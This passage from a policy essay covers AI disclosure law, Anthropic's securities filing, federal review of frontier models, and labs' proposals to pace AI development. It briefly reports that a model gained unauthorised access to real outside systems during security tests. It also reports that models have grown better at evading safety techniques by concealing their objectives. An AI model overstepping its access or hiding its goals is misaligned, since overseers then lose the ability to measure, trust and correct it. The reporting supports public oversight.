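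It is less certain whether Anthropic published the system card on time. Some outside partners had the model for several weeks before the card came out on April 7. That was on time if they were mainly evaluating the model, but the card was due in March if they were already using the model to secure their products. The law gives developers a lot of leeway, because almost any early customer can be described as a tester.

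AB 2013 probably didn't apply, because Anthropic had not made the model "publicly available to Californians". If so, its duty to describe the training data began on June 9, when Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, went on sale. A company can therefore avoid California's only rule on training data by releasing its best model only to a few dozen partners.

The system card contained far more than SB 53 required. California requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, which could have fit on a short web page. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was largely worried about people using Mythos Preview to build exploits, and a human attacker who directs the model doesn't fit that definition. SB 53 probably covered the tests in which the model attacked networks by itself,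 but much of the card's evidence on hacking was voluntary, as were its long accounts of the model misbehaving in tests.

There was a "meaningful" requirement to disclose training data. The EU required developers of new models to disclose a list of scraped domains, and such a list can show a newspaper whether a developer took its articles. VandeHei and Allen were right that no meaningful public disclosure was required for computing power, model size and training methods, because even the EU collects that information only for regulators. They should have limited their claim to those subjects, or at least kept the word "federal".

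### What securities law revealed

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose facts that matter to investors, whatever their business. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or leaves out something important, and the damages depend on how much the investors lost. When Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, such lawsuits were a much bigger threat than a $1 million fine.

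Anthropic's S-1 contained several facts that no AI law would have made it publish. One, Nolan reports, was that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. SB 53 would have required only a confidential report, and only if these incidents had caused serious harm, or if the model had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

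EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed, as a warning to investors about growth, that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. The figure also gives the public a rough idea of how much misuse gets past Anthropic's filters, at least for a while. None of the laws above requires a developer to publish such a figure.

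The third disclosure requirement came from the FTC. Franzen reports that the commission asked Anthropic in October for information about consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* shows that OpenAI received a demand too. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company published its S-1. Such a demand forces a company to give the federal government information, but only about the subject of one investigation.

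Anthropic also had to explain who controls it. The cover of its prospectus describes a trust that can choose a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Investors, employees and regulators can now see who could stop a release, a question the Future of Life Institute had found unclear at Google DeepMind.

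The long list of risk warnings got more attention than these facts but is less informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 94 pages of them, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a chance that the whole insurance industry couldn't cover a severe AI accident. An expert on share sales told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies have a good reason to write them, since investors can't easily sue over a risk they were told about.

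Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If so, future safety reports could be less reliable than today's even if the company writes them honestly.

Securities law is a limited way to inform the public. It protects investors, so a company can leave out a danger that wouldn't affect its finances. Anthropic's S-1 came out almost six months after the column because that was when the company chose to sell shares to the public, and a lab that stays private never has to file one.

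### Federal action after the column

When the column appeared, the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. In February, Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful military use, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a social media post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

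The courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, in an opinion that Mowshowitz's *AI #162* called scathing. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. But Nolan reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

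The edition of Axios AM that led with the column also reported that White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. One source called the guidance a way to "save face" (Axios, 2026). Two days later, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the administration's hands-off approach to AI as breaking down under pressure from more powerful models.

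In early May, some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models, but not the power to block them. The White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. By mid-May, a draft order had some compulsory elements and a review period of up to 90 days, according to CPO Magazine.

Trump called off the signing hours before it was due. Axios was told that this was mainly because he "just hates regulation", and that his AI adviser David Sacks and some technology executives had also opposed the order. On June 2 he signed a weaker order, Executive Order 14409.

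The June order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials were to decide by August 1 which models it covered, using a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability, as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. IAPS, an AI policy institute, pointed out that the order didn't explain how much of this the public would learn, and one of its researchers thought the test should also cover other abilities relevant to national security. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

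Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Fortune (2026) counted this as the second time the federal government had blacklisted the company. The action gave developers good reason to treat the voluntary review as nearly compulsory. By July, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models approved, the companies and the government were praising each other for their cooperation. According to Axios, the praise hid an avoidable scramble.

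Within three months of the column, the federal government went from having no formal role in releases to effectively approving them. None of this required companies to tell the public anything, and the public still relied on California, the EU and the companies themselves for information.

Trump's statements in the autumn left it unclear what would come next. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust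 regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These positions are compatible if he wants the government to be able to intervene in particular cases without being bound by general rules. That would also fit what his administration did in June. But it would be bad for transparency, because the government can make case-by-case decisions in private, whereas a disclosure law has to set out in advance what everyone must publish.

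On March 26, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would make developers disclose their training methods, risks and testing without imposing any other duties. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would go further by requiring evaluations of some models before release, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would combine transparency rules with security testing. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March, but a week later Axios (2026) reported "no roadmap" for passing anything and a widening rift among Republicans. None of these bills appears to have become law since.

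### Should there be a federal disclosure law?

The best argument for a federal law is that voluntary disclosure varies by company. California's legislators gave this reason in SB 53, where they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Stanford's scores support this finding, since xAI got 14 points and Anthropic got 46.

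Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the company wanted Congress to require AI developers to publicly disclose their safety and risk assessment practices. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, defends AB 2013 in its brief *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies control the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. A free-speech group's support for the law matters because xAI claims that the law violates free speech.

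Opponents worry most about competition. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might really want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks and others fear that safety rules would protect the biggest companies by making it harder to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

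This is a serious objection to licensing and compulsory testing. An open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so a cautious regulator would probably delay open models longest, which would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection is much weaker against disclosure, because SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties, and IBM, which releases its main model openly, scored 95 in the transparency index. Vance is right to be suspicious of Anthropic's motives, because a law that requires what Anthropic already publishes would create almost no extra work for it and would burden its less open rivals, but such a law could still be useful to the public.

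Companies also object to disclosing trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target. A federal law could address both concerns as SB 53 does, by letting companies redact information if they explain the redactions, but companies could also use redactions to hide embarrassing facts.

Anyone in the country can already read the reports that California requires, so a federal law would help mainly by filling gaps in the state's rules. Congress could require developers to publish the computing power they used, extend risk reports to cover hacking directed by people, and apply the training-data rule to restricted models such as Mythos Preview.

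SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the December 2025 order aimed for a single national standard. If Congress replaced California's law with a weak disclosure law, the public could know less about AI models than it would with no federal law.

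## Whether growth and capability outran disclosure and oversight

VandeHei and Allen listed Anthropic's sales, Mythos, falling transparency and missing federal rules side by side and called the whole list a warning. A reader could easily conclude that growth and capability have outrun disclosure and federal oversight, but they never wrote that. Their closing sentence is about the public's understanding, and their closest remark about oversight was that government, among other institutions, isn't "remotely ready" for AI.

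### The argument in steps

To get there, a reader has to add two premises to the five that the column supplies.

| Step | Claim | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than any other company's ever has | Column |
| 2 | Anthropic built a model it judged too dangerous to release, and other developers might not hold back | Column |
| 3 | AI is speeding up the development of AI | Column |
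| 4 | AI companies disclose less than they used to | Column |
| 5 | No federal law makes them tell the public about their models | Column |
| 6 | The more capable AI becomes, the more the public and the government need to know about it | Reader |
| 7 | State law, foreign law and voluntary disclosure don't meet that need | Reader |
| Conclusion | Growth and capability have outrun disclosure and federal oversight | Reader |

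Most of the column's premises could be true of a harmless industry, such as video games. Nobody would be alarmed if one studio's sales soared, software sped up game design, studios published less about how they work, and no federal law required them to publish more. The premise about Mythos is alarming because it gives the public and the government a reason to need the information.

Revenue matters least, because Mythos Preview would have been just as good at building exploits if Anthropic's sales had been flat. Growth is relevant only if it makes a company less willing to hold a model back. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, a critical newsletter article, argues that it does, describing a company "whose growth rate makes caution impossible". "Impossible" is too strong, since Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate and its decision to withhold Mythos Preview on consecutive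 days. But it put a similar model on general sale nine weeks later, so growth may well have shortened the wait.

### What "outran" could mean

Whether growth and capability outran disclosure can't be measured directly, because the three have no common scale. Revenue is measured in dollars, transparency in points out of 100, and capability in whatever units a benchmark uses. Converting the changes to percentages doesn't solve the problem. The transparency index's fall from 58 to 40 is a 31% drop in what companies disclose, but it is also a 43% rise in what they withhold, from 42 points to 60. Neither percentage can be usefully compared with a thirtyfold rise in sales.

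Capability has no natural unit either. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, notes that someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Indexes that merge many benchmarks have a similar weakness, because their modelling assumptions determine how much each extra point is worth.

"Outran" could still mean that capability and sales rose while disclosure fell. The evidence only partly supports this. Labs did become more secretive about training, but the average transparency score fell mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored, and Anthropic was publishing more about risk than before. Such a divergence also isn't necessarily worrying. If companies had once disclosed far more than anybody needed, they could disclose less without doing harm, even as their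 models improved.

"Outran" could also mean that disclosure and oversight fall short of what the technology now requires. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs had warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree.

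Disclosure can fall further short of what oversight needs even if no transparency score falls. If the transparency index had stayed at 58 while models learned to break into corporate networks, the shortfall would still have grown. Showing that a shortfall exists, though, requires specifying what oversight needs. In April 2026, an official responsible for protecting power stations needed to know what Mythos Preview could do before outside companies received it. No federal law entitled the official to that information, and Anthropic's briefings were voluntary. This is a real gap between disclosure and what oversight needs, and the column's premises support this reading best.

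This conclusion is also narrower than the one in the table, because it covers only dangerous abilities and the federal government's right to hear about them. The size of the training data, which affects the transparency index, would not have helped the official.

Others reached the broader conclusion independently. Stanford HAI introduced the third report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, in November and said the report describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

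### Does commercial success make companies secretive?

Discussing growth and secrecy together suggests that growth causes secrecy, though VandeHei and Allen didn't write that. If it did, small developers should disclose more than successful ones, and companies should disclose less as they grow.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is a clear counterexample. It has a tiny fraction of Google's sales, yet its score is among the lowest in the transparency index's history. According to Stanford HAI, it shares nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. IBM, a far larger business, has the highest score ever, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it earns most of its money from other products and would lose little if a rival copied its models.

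Anthropic is the best test because it has grown so much. Its revenue run rate rose ninefold during 2025, while its transparency score fell by only five points from the previous edition. Meta gives its main models away, and its score fell by 29 points. In September 2026, when its sales were much higher again, Anthropic acknowledged that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and published three kinds of measurement that labs had mostly kept private: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

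Stanford's researchers infer from differences like these that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Their data don't fully support that, because the companies also face different incentives, which could explain some of the variation. IBM, for example, may be more open because openness is good for its business.

Growth and secrecy could also rise together because something else drives both, such as competition or copyright lawsuits. Competition to build better models brings in customers and revenue, and it also makes each training method more valuable to rivals. A company that earns billions from its models is also a much more attractive target for lawsuits by copyright owners.

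If these are the causes, we would expect labs to withhold information about training while still publishing plenty about risk. Anthropic fits that pattern well, but OpenAI fits it less well because it also disclosed less about misuse. Commercial success can even increase disclosure, as when Anthropic's share sale forced it to publish a prospectus. Thirteen companies and three editions of an index are too little data to separate these causes, but they are enough to reject the simple claim that commercial success makes a company less open.

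### Two imaginary labs

If a lab's sales grew tenfold in a year and it published everything, including its training data, computing power, test results and internal incidents, the complaint about disclosure would disappear. But the worry about oversight would remain, because even if a test showed that the lab's next model could shut down a hospital's computers, the government would have no law under which to stop the release. VandeHei and Allen's worry about public understanding would also remain, because the public might not notice that result among thousands of pages.

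The second lab tells a regulator everything but publishes nothing, so it would score zero on the transparency index. Yet if the regulator had good staff and the power to block releases, this lab would be under much better oversight than the first. The public, however, would have no way to tell whether the regulator was doing its job or had become friendly with the company.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came fairly close to this second case. Anthropic could redact the report, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing. But METR is not a regulator, and it could not have ordered Anthropic to act if it had found something alarming.

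The two labs show that disclosure and oversight have to be argued separately. They also show that revenue matters little to these judgements, which would be the same if either lab had grown faster or slower.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The column relies heavily on statements by the labs' own leaders. Critics reply that these people profit from frightening the public, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one and strict rules might hold back smaller competitors. Tech Trenches calls Amodei's warnings indistinguishable from marketing and notes that he was OpenAI's research vice president when it withheld GPT-2. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic's safety work gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, calls this suspicion familiar but rejects it, and thinks Amodei feels obliged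 to describe what he believes is coming.

Ojha's judgement of Amodei's character won't persuade a sceptic, but Tech Trenches' best evidence is also weaker than it seems. Tech Trenches argues that refusing the Pentagon's terms was the best advertising Anthropic ever had, because Claude reached the top of the App Store and revenue rose from $14 billion to $30 billion by April. But people who download an app mostly buy subscriptions, which made up perhaps $6 billion of the April run rate. Even if every subscriber had joined after the refusal, subscriptions would account for less than 40% of the rise. Most of it came from businesses and developers paying for usage.

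If responsible behaviour wins a lab good engineers and some customers, it recovers part of its cost, and outsiders can't infer much about the lab's sincerity from it. This complicates the usual defence of the labs, which is that they have done things that cost them money. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. But he also explained in the essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it.

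Investors didn't treat Anthropic's latest restraint as a serious cost either. The company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced a training delay, according to Reuters figures quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's rise is weak evidence, since the shares had dipped below $83 the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

Resignations are better evidence, because people who leave usually give up pay and have no product to sell. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was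 strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. The resignations show that some of the people giving these warnings believe them, but don't prove that the warnings are correct.

A company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true. It can exaggerate a real danger for profit, and the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute would still be valid even if Anthropic had announced Mythos purely to sell shares. The marketing objection is a good reason to discount the labs' forecasts and descriptions, but it does little to weaken evidence that other people collected.

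### Restraint without a regulator

Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and in the autumn the labs went further and proposed to slow themselves down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

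#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* rules out any incident, though ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) could give the impression that there was one. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

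Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they will have better methods when pretraining starts and can make up most of the lost time. The estimate doesn't measure whether Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, which was one of the main aims.

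Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable. Axios covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's estimates alongside estimates for the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

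| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
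| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sources aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also assumes that labs keep the wait in place throughout the period when AI is automating research, and he stresses how uncertain his figures are. Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

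Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, which at 14 days each would mean only 12 weeks of waiting. He wants the labs to stop altogether. Lifland is more positive and thinks the experiment is useful practice for longer waits.

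Outsiders can't easily check whether the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an insider would expose such a public sham. Amodei has a better answer, which is to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun doing this, and a White House accord has since encouraged other labs to take similar steps.

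#### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." His criticism is harsh but understandable, since the two principles he quotes contain no number and don't specify who would judge the safeguards.

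The most concrete part came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested a shared yardstick a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

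Four days after OpenAI's statement, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. Kaplan cautioned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models are rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

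Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of a capability gain that a limit on perplexity would have missed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that labs could game a perplexity limit. For example, a lab could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse, so it would appear further from the limit without being much less dangerous. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than asking labs to write their own arguments that a model is safe. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that labs would be difficult to compare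 and that the measure ignores progress after pretraining.

Kaplan's criticism is right, although criticizing a rival's measure is convenient for Anthropic. The exchange led both companies to publish loss curves, which labs rarely share and which no US law required the companies to release.

#### Why labs can't replace a regulator

A lab's promise binds only that lab, and the lab can drop it when a competitor gets ahead. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company, including their own, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

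Amodei wants legislation in addition to Anthropic's own measures. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits, and would let the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. If Congress passed all of this, it would close most of the gap that Mythos exposed in April.

Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but thinks Amodei underestimates the rest of the problem. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he doesn't expect a slowdown within the United States to achieve it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants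 any blocking to follow a clear process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather the government made them than the companies.
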